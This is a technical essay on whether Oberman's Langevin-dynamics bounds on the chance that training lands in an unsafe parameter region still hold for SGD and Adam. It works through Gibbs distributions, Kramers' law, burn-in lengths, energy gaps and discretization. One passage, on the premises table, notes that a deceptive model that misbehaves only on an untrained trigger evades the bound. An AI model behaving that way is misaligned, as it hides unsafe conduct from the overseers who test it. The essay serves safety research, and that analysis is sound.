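# Do safety guarantees derived from Langevin models of training hold for SGD and Adam?

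## Langevin dynamics, SGD and Adam

Langevin dynamics is a mathematical model of a particle moving under a steady downhill pull and random kicks. Physicists devised it for particles suspended in a fluid. Machine-learning theorists use it as a simplified model of neural network training, where the particle's position represents the network's parameters and its height represents the training error. They find it useful because its long-run behaviour has an exact formula. But engineers train networks with other algorithms, mostly variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, for which nobody has such a formula in general.

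Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own, and they bound the chance that training produces a dangerous version of it. Their argument doesn't specify how the parameters move during training. Oberman (2026), one of the co-authors, addresses this question in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*. He models training as Langevin dynamics and proves that, for a well-behaved loss, the chance of finding the parameters in an unsafe region U becomes very small after enough training time. Whether that result holds for SGD or Adam depends on how far those algorithms depart from Langevin dynamics.

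### The loss and its noisy gradient

Write θ for the list of all $d$ parameters of a network. The training loss J is an average over $N$ training examples,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(\theta),$$

where $\ell_n$ measures the network's error on example $n$. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small move the opposite way lowers it. Computing ∇J exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset, which is far too slow to do at every step. Practitioners instead draw a random minibatch of $B$ examples and average the gradient over those:

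$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_n(\theta).$$

The average of $g$ over all possible draws is $\nabla J$. The difference on a single draw, $g - \nabla J$, is the gradient noise. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. The diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each parameter, and the off-diagonal entries measure how the noise in different parameters varies together. If $C$ is the noise covariance for a single randomly drawn example, then $\Sigma = C/B$, because averaging over $B$ independently drawn examples divides the covariance by $B$.

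This noise comes from the data and the current parameters rather than from anyone's choice, and it changes as the parameters change. Where a network fits every example perfectly, every $\nabla\ell_n$ is zero and the noise disappears.

### The update rules

SGD takes the minibatch gradient at face value. With $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$ and η for the learning rate,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k.$$

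SGD with momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_k = \mu\, m_{k-1} + g_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, m_k.$$

The coefficient μ lies between 0 and 1. At μ = 0.9, a common choice, a gradient from ten steps ago keeps about a third of its original weight. If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to ten times the length of plain SGD steps.

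Adam dates from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still ranks it among the most commonly used optimizers of its type. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and does all the arithmetic separately for each parameter:

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_k^2,$$

$$\hat m_k = \frac{m_k}{1-\beta_1^k}, \qquad \hat v_k = \frac{v_k}{1-\beta_2^k}, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\epsilon}.$$

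Kingma and Ba's default values are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so the average $m$ covers roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes Adam as momentum combined with RMSprop, an earlier optimizer that divides each gradient coordinate by its recent typical size. Adam's preconditioner is the factor $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\epsilon)$, which performs this division.

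The quantities with hats correct for a poor start. Both averages begin at zero, so after one step $m$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v$ a thousandth of its square; without the correction the first step would come out about three times too long. With it, every parameter moves by almost exactly η on the first step, however large or small its gradient. (Theorists often simplify here. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) omits the correction and starts $v$ at a positive value instead.)

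Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant doesn't change Adam's step at any point in training, because it multiplies $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by the same constant. They also show that η roughly caps how far any parameter can move in one step, except when the parameter's gradient has been zero at every earlier step. In that case, with the default settings, the parameter moves by at most about 3.2η. In SGD, by contrast, a gradient ten times larger makes the step ten times longer, scaling both the noise and the signal.

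### Brownian motion, Langevin dynamics and the Gibbs distribution

Brownian motion is the jitter of a pollen grain in water as molecules hit it. Mathematically, it is a random path, usually written $W$. Its displacement over any time interval of length $t$ is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $t$ in each direction, and is independent of the path before that interval. The typical displacement therefore grows like $\sqrt{t}$.

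Langevin dynamics adds this jitter to a downhill slide:

$$d\theta = -\nabla J(\theta)\,dt + \sigma\, dW.$$

The first term is gradient descent in continuous time. The second is noise of equal strength in every direction, and its noise level σ² acts as a temperature. At σ² = 0 the parameters roll to the nearest minimum and stop. At any positive value they never stop, and what settles down is their distribution. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics, gives the formula for this stationary distribution, which exists as long as the loss grows fast enough far from the origin. In the present notation its density is

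$$\pi(\theta) \propto e^{-2J(\theta)/\sigma^2}.$$

This is the Gibbs distribution, which depends only on the loss and the noise level, not on where training started or the path it took. With σ² = 0.01, a point whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's has a density lower by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A safety argument can use this property, because if every model in U has a loss well above the minimum, the Gibbs density is small throughout U.

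A region of low density can still have high probability, because a region of higher loss may have vastly more volume. For a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss in $d$ dimensions, the average loss under the Gibbs distribution exceeds the minimum by dσ²/4. With a billion parameters, all constrained by the bowl, σ² would have to be below 4 × 10⁻⁹ for that average excess to stay under 1. In high dimension the parameters spend essentially no time at the bottom of the bowl, so any bound on U has to account for volume as well as loss.

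Running Langevin dynamics on a computer means chopping time into steps of length η. Over one such step the Brownian term contributes Gaussian noise of variance ησ² in each direction. In 2011 Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed doing this with minibatch gradients:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian random numbers. This is SGLD, minibatch gradient descent with noise added on purpose. The minibatch noise is still there, but its variance per step is proportional to η², while that of the added noise is proportional to η. Shrink the step and the added noise dominates. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, note the price, which is that small steps also slow the approach to the stationary distribution.

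Oberman's claim that SGLD realizes the Langevin model exactly is true only in the limit as the step size η goes to zero. At any fixed η, some minibatch noise and time-discretization error remain.

### One SGD step as one step of a diffusion

Ordinary SGD has no added noise, so its link to the Langevin equation has to come through the gradient noise. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, set out the standard matching. Split the minibatch gradient into the true gradient and the noise:

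$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\nabla J(\theta_k) - \eta\,(g_k - \nabla J(\theta_k)).$$

The random part of the step has mean zero and covariance η²Σ. Now take a diffusion, meaning a continuous random process driven by Brownian motion, with drift −∇J, and advance it by a short time η. The drift moves θ by −η∇J, just as in SGD. The random part has a covariance of η times whatever the diffusion's covariance per unit time is. For the two to agree, that quantity must be ηΣ. This gives

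$$d\theta = -\nabla J(\theta)\,dt + \big(\eta\,\Sigma(\theta)\big)^{1/2}\, dW, \qquad t = \eta k.$$

The agreement is between distributions, not individual runs. A particular sequence of minibatches is unrelated to any particular Brownian path, so the theory compares averages of smooth functions of θ over many runs (weak approximation). How small η must be for a close match is a separate question.

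Every theorem about Langevin dynamics measures training in diffusion time, and 100,000 steps at η = 0.001 amount to only 100 units of it.

The equation above is still not Langevin dynamics, which has one number σ² where SGD has a whole matrix ηΣ(θ). The usual way to get a single number is to average over directions:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d} = \frac{\eta}{B}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr} C}{d},$$

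where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If Σ had just two directions, with variances 9 and 1, then at η = 0.01 the averaged noise level would be 0.05, against true values of 0.09 and 0.01.

Mandt and colleagues derive the stationary distribution of the SGD diffusion near a quadratic minimum, taking Σ as constant there. Their formula implies an average excess loss of η tr Σ/4, regardless of how the noise is spread across directions. Langevin dynamics at the averaged σ² gives the same average, but the excess loss can come from completely different parts of parameter space, and this difference is what matters for a bound on a specific region U. Mandt and colleagues add that the assumptions behind such calculations often fail early in training, before the parameters come near an optimum.

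If the formula for σ² is roughly right, the learning rate and batch size should matter mainly through their ratio η/B. Experiments support this over a middle range of learning rates and batch sizes. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) reports, for several networks and datasets, that multiplying both by the same factor left the outcome of training approximately unchanged, and *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) found that the noise measured during training depends primarily on the ratio. *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (2023) calls η/B the temperature of SGD but identifies a critical batch size above which the ratio no longer determines the result. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) explains why the scaling also fails at large learning rates and at small batch sizes.

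Most training runs also lower η over time. The matched σ² then falls too, so there is no single Gibbs distribution for the parameters to converge to.

### Escape from a basin

A real loss surface has many minima. Suppose the parameters sit in one basin, and the easiest route to another goes over a pass whose loss is ΔJ higher than the floor they start from. Kramers' law gives the average time Langevin dynamics takes to get across:

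$$\text{mean crossing time} \approx c\; e^{2\Delta J/\sigma^2}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the curvature of the loss at the floor and at the pass. For example, crossing is quicker when the pass is broad from side to side. The exponential factor usually has a much larger effect than $c$. With ΔJ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.01 it is about 22,000, and halving σ² raises it to 485 million. The law applies when the noise is small, and Berglund reports that mathematicians first fully proved it in more than one dimension in 2004. He also cites a theorem that the crossing time is nearly memoryless when the noise is small, so how long a run has already stayed put barely changes how much longer it is likely to stay.

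A high barrier around an unsafe basin keeps out a run that starts elsewhere for a very long time, but it also traps a run that starts inside for just as long. The Gibbs distribution may therefore assign that basin a negligible probability without describing what happens within a feasible training time.

### What the probability is over

Bengio and colleagues define a training process as a probability distribution over training trajectories, with randomness from sources such as the initial parameters, minibatch sampling and SGD noise. Oberman also uses a distribution over trajectories, with Brownian motion as the source of noise. Both guarantees limit the probability that θ lies in U at a given time $t$.

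A bound of one in a million means that if training were repeated many times with the same data, architecture, loss and settings but a new random seed each time, at most one run in a million, on average, would have its parameters in U at time $t$. The randomness can come from the initialization, the order of the minibatches and, for SGLD, the injected noise. In fine-tuning with SGD from one fixed checkpoint, only the minibatch order is random. The bound does not cover uncertainty about whether the designers defined U correctly, or the variety of prompts the finished model will receive. It also applies to only one time $t$, and the chance that a run's parameters are in U at some point during training can be much larger.

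### Where real training departs from the model

Oberman states openly that continuous time and equal noise in all directions are idealizations, and takes them as given. SGD and Adam differ from Langevin dynamics in five ways that could affect a bound on U:

- Their steps are finite. The diffusion describes SGD in the limit of small η, and practitioners tend to choose η as large as training will tolerate.
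- The gradient noise is unequal. Its covariance ηΣ(θ) varies from one direction to another and from one place to another, where the Langevin equation has a constant σ².
- The noise need not be Gaussian. The usual justification, which Boffi and Slotine (2018), in *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Distributed Stochastic Gradient*, spell out, is that a minibatch gradient averages many examples and so obeys the central limit theorem. That takes a large enough batch, and single-example gradients without too many extreme values.
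- Momentum and Adam have memory. Their next step depends on earlier gradients, so the current θ alone no longer determines the odds of where the parameters go next.
- Adam rescales the gradient coordinate by coordinate, so even with no noise at all its path is not the steepest way down J.

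## The bound on entering an unsafe region

Assuming that training is Langevin dynamics, Oberman bounds the probability that the parameters are in U once training has reached equilibrium, and then bounds how much larger that probability can be before then. He assumes that the loss is a single smooth bowl, with curvature between $m > 0$ and $L$ in every direction at every point. Such a loss is called strongly convex, and the ratio κ = L/m is its condition number. He also assumes an energy gap Δ, meaning that every model in U has a loss at least Δ above the minimum J*.

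### The probability of U at equilibrium

The Gibbs density at θ is $e^{-2(J(\theta)-J^*)/\sigma^2}$ divided by a constant $Z$, the integral of that exponential over all parameters. Inside U the exponential is at most $e^{-2\Delta/\sigma^2}$. The bowl is nowhere more sharply curved than $L$, so $Z$ is at least as large as the matching Gaussian integral, $(\pi\sigma^2/L)^{d/2}$. Multiplying the largest possible density by the volume of U gives

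$$\pi(U) \;\le\; \operatorname{vol}(U)\; e^{-2\Delta/\sigma^2} \left(\frac{L}{\pi\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

(The π on the left is the Gibbs distribution, and the π on the right is the number 3.14.) Oberman writes this as $Ke^{-Ad/2}$, with $A = \log(\pi\sigma^2/L)$. If $\pi\sigma^2 > L$, $A$ is positive and the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters $d$ grows. This is the high-noise form of the bound, where strong noise spreads the parameters over a very large volume and U occupies a small part of it.

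With weak noise Oberman uses distance instead. Under the Gibbs distribution the distance from the minimum averages at most $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/2m}$, and larger distances are rare in the way that large values of a Gaussian are. A model with excess loss Δ must sit at least $\sqrt{2\Delta/L}$ from the minimum, because the bowl cannot rise faster than its largest curvature allows. If that distance is the larger of the two, U lies out in the tail. Write $R$ for the ratio of Δ to κdσ²/4. For $R > 1$ his bound is then

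$$\pi(U) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{2}\big(\sqrt{R}-1\big)^2\Big).$$

This is the energy-barrier form of the bound. When $R$ is well above 1, the bound is close to $e^{-2\Delta/(\kappa\sigma^2)}$, the ordinary Gibbs factor with its exponent divided by the condition number $\kappa$. The bound gives no useful limit when $R$ is below 1.

Oberman also combines the two forms into one expression, $e^{-\max(A,R)\,d/2}$, which drops the "−1" in the formula above. This omission is harmless when $R$ is large but makes the bound wrong when $R$ is small. For example, if the loss is a perfectly round quadratic bowl and U is every model whose excess loss is more than half the equilibrium average, then $R$ = 1/2. The combined expression is then at most $e^{-d/4}$, even though U contains almost all the probability. The separate barrier form is safer to use.

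### The probability of U during training

Write $\nu_t(U)$ for the probability that θ is in U at time $t$. How far $\nu_t(U)$ can stray from $\pi(U)$ depends on how badly the starting distribution matches the Gibbs distribution. Oberman measures the mismatch by the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \int \Big(\frac{\nu_0}{\pi} - 1\Big)^2 d\pi,$$

which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the start puts probability where the Gibbs distribution has little. His theorem is

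$$\nu_t(U) \;\le\; \pi(U)\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{\pi(U)}}\; e^{-mt}\right).$$

The proof tracks the ratio $\nu_t/\pi$, which tends to 1 everywhere as training proceeds. Strong convexity implies a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function in terms of its average squared slope. By this inequality, the root-mean-square distance between $\nu_t/\pi$ and 1 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$, so the spectral gap is at least $m$. The noise level σ² affects the equilibrium but not this guaranteed rate.

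The result for the whole distribution implies a bound for U. The excess $\nu_t(U)-\pi(U)$ is the average, under π, of $\nu_t/\pi - 1$ times the function that equals 1 on U and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting $\pi(U)$ from that function leaves the average unchanged and reduces the function's root-mean-square size to at most $\sqrt{\pi(U)}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the excess by $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\pi(U)}\,e^{-mt}$, whatever the shape of U.

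After a burn-in of

$$t = \frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{\chi^2}{\pi(U)}$$

the probability of U is at most twice its equilibrium value. If $\pi(U)$ is of order $e^{-Ad/2}$, the burn-in contains a term $Ad/4m$, which is proportional to the number of parameters. For a Gaussian start, log χ² can also be of order $d$.

### A run that passes through U

Oberman's one-dimensional example shows why some burn-in is unavoidable. Take J = θ²/2 and σ² = 2, so that the Gibbs distribution is the standard Gaussian and $m$ = 1. Start every run at θ = 10 and let U be the interval [4, 6]. At equilibrium U has probability 0.000032. But the runs have to get there from 10. At time $t$ their distribution is Gaussian with mean $10e^{-t}$ and variance $1-e^{-2t}$, so the probability of U follows by direct calculation:

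| Time | Mean of θ | Probability of U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00023 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.000032 |

At $t$ = log 2 the distribution is centred on the middle of U and three quarters of the runs are inside (Oberman rounds the figure to 0.7), about 24,000 times the equilibrium share. The probability of being in U remains more than twice the equilibrium share until about $t$ = 4. Every run enters U, because a continuous path from 10 to near 0 must cross [4, 6]. The equilibrium figure would not protect a developer who stopped training at a bad moment or deployed intermediate checkpoints.

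Oberman has one bound with no burn-in. Let $M$ be the largest value of $\nu_0/\pi$ anywhere. Then at every time

$$\nu_t(U) \le M\,\pi(U).$$

The ceiling holds because Langevin dynamics averages the ratio $\nu_t/\pi$ over nearby parameters, and averaging can't raise a maximum. It is tighter than the relaxation bound early on, but the relaxation bound is tighter later. In the example, $M$ is infinite because the start is a single point, which has probability zero under the Gibbs distribution, so the ceiling gives no useful bound where the transient swelling is worst.

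### The shape of the region

To shorten the burn-in, Oberman defines a local relaxation rate for each region U. The probability that a run is in U at time $t$ depends on its starting parameters θ, and the local rate is the exponential rate at which this dependence decays. This rate can replace $m$ in the theorem. It is never smaller than $m$, and it is larger when membership in U depends little on the directions in which the starting point's influence decays most slowly.

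He works out three cases for a round quadratic bowl. In high dimensions, its Gibbs distribution is concentrated in a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/2m}$.

- **A small ball around the minimum.** The loss is lowest here but there is hardly any volume, so the equilibrium probability is exponentially small in $d$. By symmetry the local rate is exactly 2$m$.
- **A ball far outside the shell.** Entering it means climbing. Its strict rate is only $m$, because an off-centre ball always overlaps the slowest directions, but the overlap is so small that relaxation runs at 2$m$ for a time that grows with the height of the climb.
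- **A slice of the shell.** The slice can be tiny, but parameters drift along the shell into it without climbing anything. Its rate is $m$, so the shape gives no improvement.

The best of these cases halves the burn-in. That helps if the burn-in is a few thousand steps, but makes little difference if it is proportional to the number of parameters and the model has a billion of them.

The shell slice is the high-dimensional version of the interval [4, 6]. Oberman starts from a Gaussian with variance σ₀² in each direction and places U at radius $r$. With $u = r^2/(d\sigma_0^2)$, the probability of U can grow from its starting value by a factor of

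$$\exp\!\Big[\frac{d}{2}\,(u-1-\log u)\Big].$$

For $u$ = 2 and a thousand parameters, the growth factor is about $e^{153}$. U's final probability can still be small if U began with almost none. In a round bowl the distribution stays round, so U's probability can never exceed the fraction of directions U covers. Oberman takes both the growth factor and the fraction of directions from the safety bound of Bengio and colleagues. In a stretched bowl the distribution stretches too, and the limit weakens by a factor of up to $\kappa^{d/2}$, even for a well-chosen starting variance. At κ = 100, the limit is useful only if U is a cone within about six degrees of its axis.

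### The premises, and unsafe models with low loss

| Premise | Where Oberman uses it | What he says of it |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics at one fixed noise level | Every result | An idealization; a corollary covers small discrete steps, with an extra error |
| Curvature at least $m$ everywhere | Equilibrium bounds and relaxation rate | The trajectory bounds need only a spectral gap |
| Curvature at most $L$ | Equilibrium bounds | These bounds depend on smoothness more heavily than the others |
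| An energy gap Δ | Barrier form | Unsafe parameters must show in the loss |
| A finite χ² at the start | Trajectory bounds | Holds for a narrow enough Gaussian start |
| A finite $M$ at the start | The ceiling | Fails for a start at one point |

The energy gap matters most for safety. J measures only error on the training data. A model that answers every training example well, and misbehaves only when it meets some trigger absent from the data, can have a loss as low as the best safe model's, which makes its energy gap zero. Oberman accepts that the theorem does not cover deceptive models of this kind. People who write about deceptive AI worry most about these models, since a model that does visibly badly in training is comparatively easy to catch.

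The high-noise form does not strictly need a gap, as the small ball around the minimum shows. With Δ = 0, it only compares volumes, and the Gibbs factor contributes nothing. The safety claim then depends on dangerous low-loss models being far scarcer than safe ones.

Strong convexity is the other big assumption, and no ordinary neural network satisfies it globally. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so its minima come in many identical copies. A strongly convex function has one minimum. Oberman's answer is that the trajectory bounds survive with any positive spectral gap in place of $m$. Suppose J is a strongly convex bowl plus a bounded bump whose highest and lowest values differ by $b$. A classical result then guarantees a gap of at least

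$$m\,e^{-2b/\sigma^2}.$$

The theorem still holds, but the burn-in may be too long to be practical. With σ² = 0.01 and $b$ = 0.05, the guaranteed rate falls by a factor of about 22,000. With σ² = 4 × 10⁻⁹, the noise level at which a billion-parameter bowl has an average excess loss of 1, the same bump lowers the guaranteed rate by a factor of $e^{25{,}000{,}000}$. This is a worst case, and many bumps slow convergence less. But where the bump creates a second basin behind a pass of that height, the actual crossing time is about as bad by Kramers' law.

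### How large the energy gap has to be

The barrier form requires a large energy gap even for a quadratic bowl. The condition $R > 1$ holds only if the gap exceeds the bowl's average excess loss, dσ²/4, multiplied by the condition number.

For a language model with a billion parameters, κ = 1,000 and an average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token (the usual unit for a language model's error), the theorem would cover only unsafe models whose loss is at least 10 nats above the minimum. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 possible tokens gives a loss of about 11.5 nats, so these models would have more or less lost the ability to predict text. The cutoff is also sharp. The bound is around $e^{-12{,}400}$ when the loss gap is 1% above the threshold, and there is no bound when the gap is just below it.

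Most of this demand is an artefact of the proof, which converts loss into distance and pays the condition number for the conversion. For an exactly quadratic loss the excess is σ²/4 times a chi-squared random variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, so a gap slightly above dσ²/4 is enough. A short argument extends this to any convex loss. Write $V = 2(J-J^*)/\sigma^2$. Stretching the parameters away from the minimum by a factor 1/(1−λ), and using convexity, shows that the average of $e^{\lambda V}$ under the Gibbs distribution is at most $(1-\lambda)^{-d}$ for any λ between 0 and 1. Choosing the best λ gives

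$$\pi(U) \le e^{-d(\tau - 1 - \log\tau)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2\Delta}{d\sigma^2} > 1.$$

The bound no longer depends on the condition number. In the example, the required loss gap falls from 10 nats to 0.02, a gap that many visibly broken models would exceed. If the loss is convex, the barrier argument is therefore stronger than Oberman's version. It still can't rule out a model whose loss is no higher than what the noise produces anyway.

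The high-noise form has a different problem. Its condition, πσ² > L, compares quantities with different units. Gibbs probabilities depend on σ² only through J/σ², so σ² has units of loss. L is a curvature, so it has units of loss divided by squared length. Expressing the parameters in a unit a thousand times smaller makes every number in θ a thousand times larger and divides L by a million. A condition that failed may then hold, even though the network is the same.

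The volume of U grows by a factor of $1000^d$ at the same time, which cancels the change. Oberman's discussion of dimension hides this cancellation by treating $K$, which contains the volume, as if it did not depend on $d$. Whether the bound is useful depends on whether U has less volume than a cube of side $\sqrt{\pi\sigma^2/L}$, which is 0.056 at σ² = 0.01 and L = 10. If U is a ball in a round bowl, the bound is useful in high dimension only if the ball's radius is below about 0.61 times the radius of the equilibrium shell. A half-space, an infinite cone and the set of all models with loss above some threshold all have infinite volume, so the high-noise form gives no useful bound for them at any noise level.

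### The burn-in in training steps

With $d$ = 10⁹ and $A$ = 1, the high-noise form gives $\pi(U)$ of order $e^{-500{,}000{,}000}$, and the part of the burn-in proportional to $d$ is 250 million divided by $m$, in diffusion time. Oberman's corollary for discrete steps requires η to be at most of order 1/L, so this part takes at least about 250 million × κ steps. That is 250 million steps for a perfectly round bowl (κ = 1) and 250 billion for κ = 1,000.

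Real training runs are much shorter than Oberman's burn-in. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with somewhat over a billion parameters, for 1,907,359 steps. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the later stages of its official recipe. Mid-training took 23,852 steps, supervised fine-tuning 13,466, preference optimization 2,905 and the first stage of reinforcement learning 2,604. Even in the perfectly round case, the burn-in is about 130 times as long as pretraining and more than 18,000 times as long as supervised fine-tuning.

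Oberman describes a burn-in of order $d$ as necessary, citing the swelling example. The example shows only that a run needs some time to get past U, and for a strongly convex loss that time need not be proportional to $d$. The theorem uses only the spectral gap, but strong convexity also provides a log-Sobolev inequality, a stronger condition that controls the process when it is still very far from equilibrium.

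*Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (Chewi, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2021) compares convergence under a spectral gap alone with convergence under a log-Sobolev inequality. It measures the mismatch by a Rényi divergence, which in the case relevant here is log(1 + χ²). The time needed to reach equilibrium grows in proportion to the initial divergence under a spectral gap alone, but only with its logarithm under a log-Sobolev inequality. These rates come from *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019), which showed that under a spectral gap alone the divergence falls linearly at first, and exponentially only once it is below 1. When the initial divergence is of order $d$, the linear phase causes the order-$d$ burn-in. *Rapid mixing for Gibbs measures in Riemannian manifolds* (2026) makes the same comparison for diffusions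 on curved spaces, where both inequalities give exponential decay but the log-Sobolev version starts from an exponentially smaller constant.

In Oberman's setting, the log-Sobolev inequality makes log(1 + χ²) shrink at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$. If a billion parameters start from a Gaussian centred on the minimum of a round bowl, with half the equilibrium variance in every direction, the initial value of log(1 + χ²) is about 144 million, and χ² falls to 1 after a time of about 19/$m$. From then on, Oberman's conversion gives $\nu_t(U) \le 2\sqrt{\pi(U)}$. The square root halves the exponent from 500 million to 250 million, so the bound is still tiny. Hypercontractivity, a related property of such processes, recovers nearly all of the lost half. After another 10/$m$ or so, $\nu_t(U)$ is at most about four times $\pi(U)$. The total time is about 29/$m$ instead of 250 million/$m$.

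Exact calculations for the quadratic bowl agree. Boursier, Chafaï and Labbé (2021), in *Universal cutoff for Dyson Ornstein Uhlenbeck process*, prove that when every run starts from the same point, the distance to equilibrium stays near its maximum and then drops abruptly. With $m$ = 1 and a start at the typical equilibrium distance from the minimum, the drop occurs at time ½ log $d$, about 10 for a billion parameters. Starting √d times farther out only raises this to log $d$, about 21. The result holds for χ² and for weaker measures of distance, and *On The Cutoff Phenomenon For Dyson-Laguerre Processes* (2025) extends the logarithmic formulas to any strength of pull and noise.

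The obstacle to the bound is now $m$ rather than the number of parameters. At the largest permitted step size, a burn-in of 29/$m$ takes about 29κ steps, which OLMo's pretraining would cover if κ were below roughly 65,000.

Measurements of trained networks suggest that $m$ is very small, if it is positive at all. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reports that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, persistently has a few large eigenvalues that stand apart from a big cluster near zero. The smallest eigenvalue limits $m$ from above and the largest limits $L$ from below, so even a convex loss with this spectrum would have a huge condition number. Negative eigenvalues would rule out convexity. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter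 model on WikiText-2, a standard text dataset, and found very large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained on. The curvature on WikiText-2 is also not the curvature of $J$, and the model need not be at a minimum of either loss.

A penalty on the size of the weights would help with the cluster of eigenvalues near zero, because adding $\frac{w}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss raises every eigenvalue by $w$. For a convex loss and $w$ = 10⁻⁴, the burn-in of 29/$m$ would be at most 290,000 units of time, or 2.9 million steps at η = 0.1, which is close to the length of a long pretraining run. Eigenvalues below $-w$ would still be negative after the penalty is added.

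### Fine-tuning inside one basin

A defender of the theorem can reply that it describes pretraining poorly and should be read as a model of fine-tuning, where the parameters start and stay in one basin. The loss then doesn't have to be convex everywhere, as long as the basin is bowl-shaped and the run is too short for the parameters to leave it.

Some evidence supports the basin picture. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that randomly changing the parameters of larger language models barely affects performance within a wide region, but that capabilities collapse outside it. They argue that benign fine-tuning confined to such a basin should preserve the model's existing capabilities. However, the landscape is consistently sharp in the worst directions, and adversarial fine-tuning moves almost along those directions.

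This supports the claim that ordinary fine-tuning stays near its starting point, but it gives less support to the theorem. A basin where performance barely changes has a flat floor, so $m$ is small and the approach to equilibrium is slow. If a safe model and an unsafe one both lie on that floor, the energy gap between them can only be small. If U lies outside the basin, a short run avoids it mainly because climbing out would take too long, and Kramers' law describes that escape time better than a bound based on reaching equilibrium.

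The other reply is that a start close to equilibrium shortens or removes the burn-in, and the theorem can require even less burn-in than its formula suggests. The formula gives the time needed to come within a factor of two of $\pi(U)$, which may be extremely small. A designer who only wants a probability below some tolerance ε needs the extra term $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\pi(U)}\,e^{-mt}$ to be below ε, and a tiny $\pi(U)$ makes that easier. In the example with half the equilibrium variance, χ² is about $e^{144{,}000{,}000}$ and $\pi(U)$ is about $e^{-500{,}000{,}000}$. Their product is so small that the extra term is negligible even at time zero, so no burn-in is needed. Similarly, the ceiling $M$ may be exponentially large in $d$ provided $\pi(U)$ is small enough to offset it. In this round bowl, a start with more than about 61% of the equilibrium standard deviation in each direction meets that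 condition.

But both bounds require a starting distribution that is spread out in every one of the billion directions. Fine-tuning usually begins from a single checkpoint, so χ² and $M$ are both infinite at time zero, and neither bound applies until the process has spread the parameters out. This takes time even if the checkpoint sits exactly at the minimum. Boursier and colleagues' formula gives a time of (¼ log $d$)/$m$ in that case, or about 5/$m$ for a billion parameters, and about 10/$m$ for a checkpoint at the typical equilibrium distance. At the largest permitted step, the 13,466 steps of OLMo's supervised fine-tuning would cover the longer time if κ were below about 1,300, but κ is likely to be much larger in a basin with a nearly flat floor.

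## When a diffusion approximates SGD closely enough

Oberman's bounds describe a continuous process, while SGD updates parameters in discrete steps. Applying the bounds to SGD requires a theorem that limits how much the two processes can differ. The standard theorem compares averages, over many runs, of smooth functions of the parameters. The error it allows is small for most purposes but far larger than the probabilities in a safety bound.

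### Weak approximation

Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters after $k$ steps of SGD and $\Theta_t$ those of a diffusion at time $t$, with both starting from the same point. The diffusion is a weak approximation of order α up to time $T$ if, for every test function $g$, there is a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on η with

$$\max_{k \le T/\eta}\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,g(\theta_k) - \mathbb{E}\,g(\Theta_{\eta k})\,\big| \;\le\; C\,\eta^{\alpha}.$$

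A test function turns the parameters into a single number. It must have α + 1 continuous derivatives, and neither the function nor those derivatives may grow faster than a polynomial. Means, variances and all higher moments qualify.

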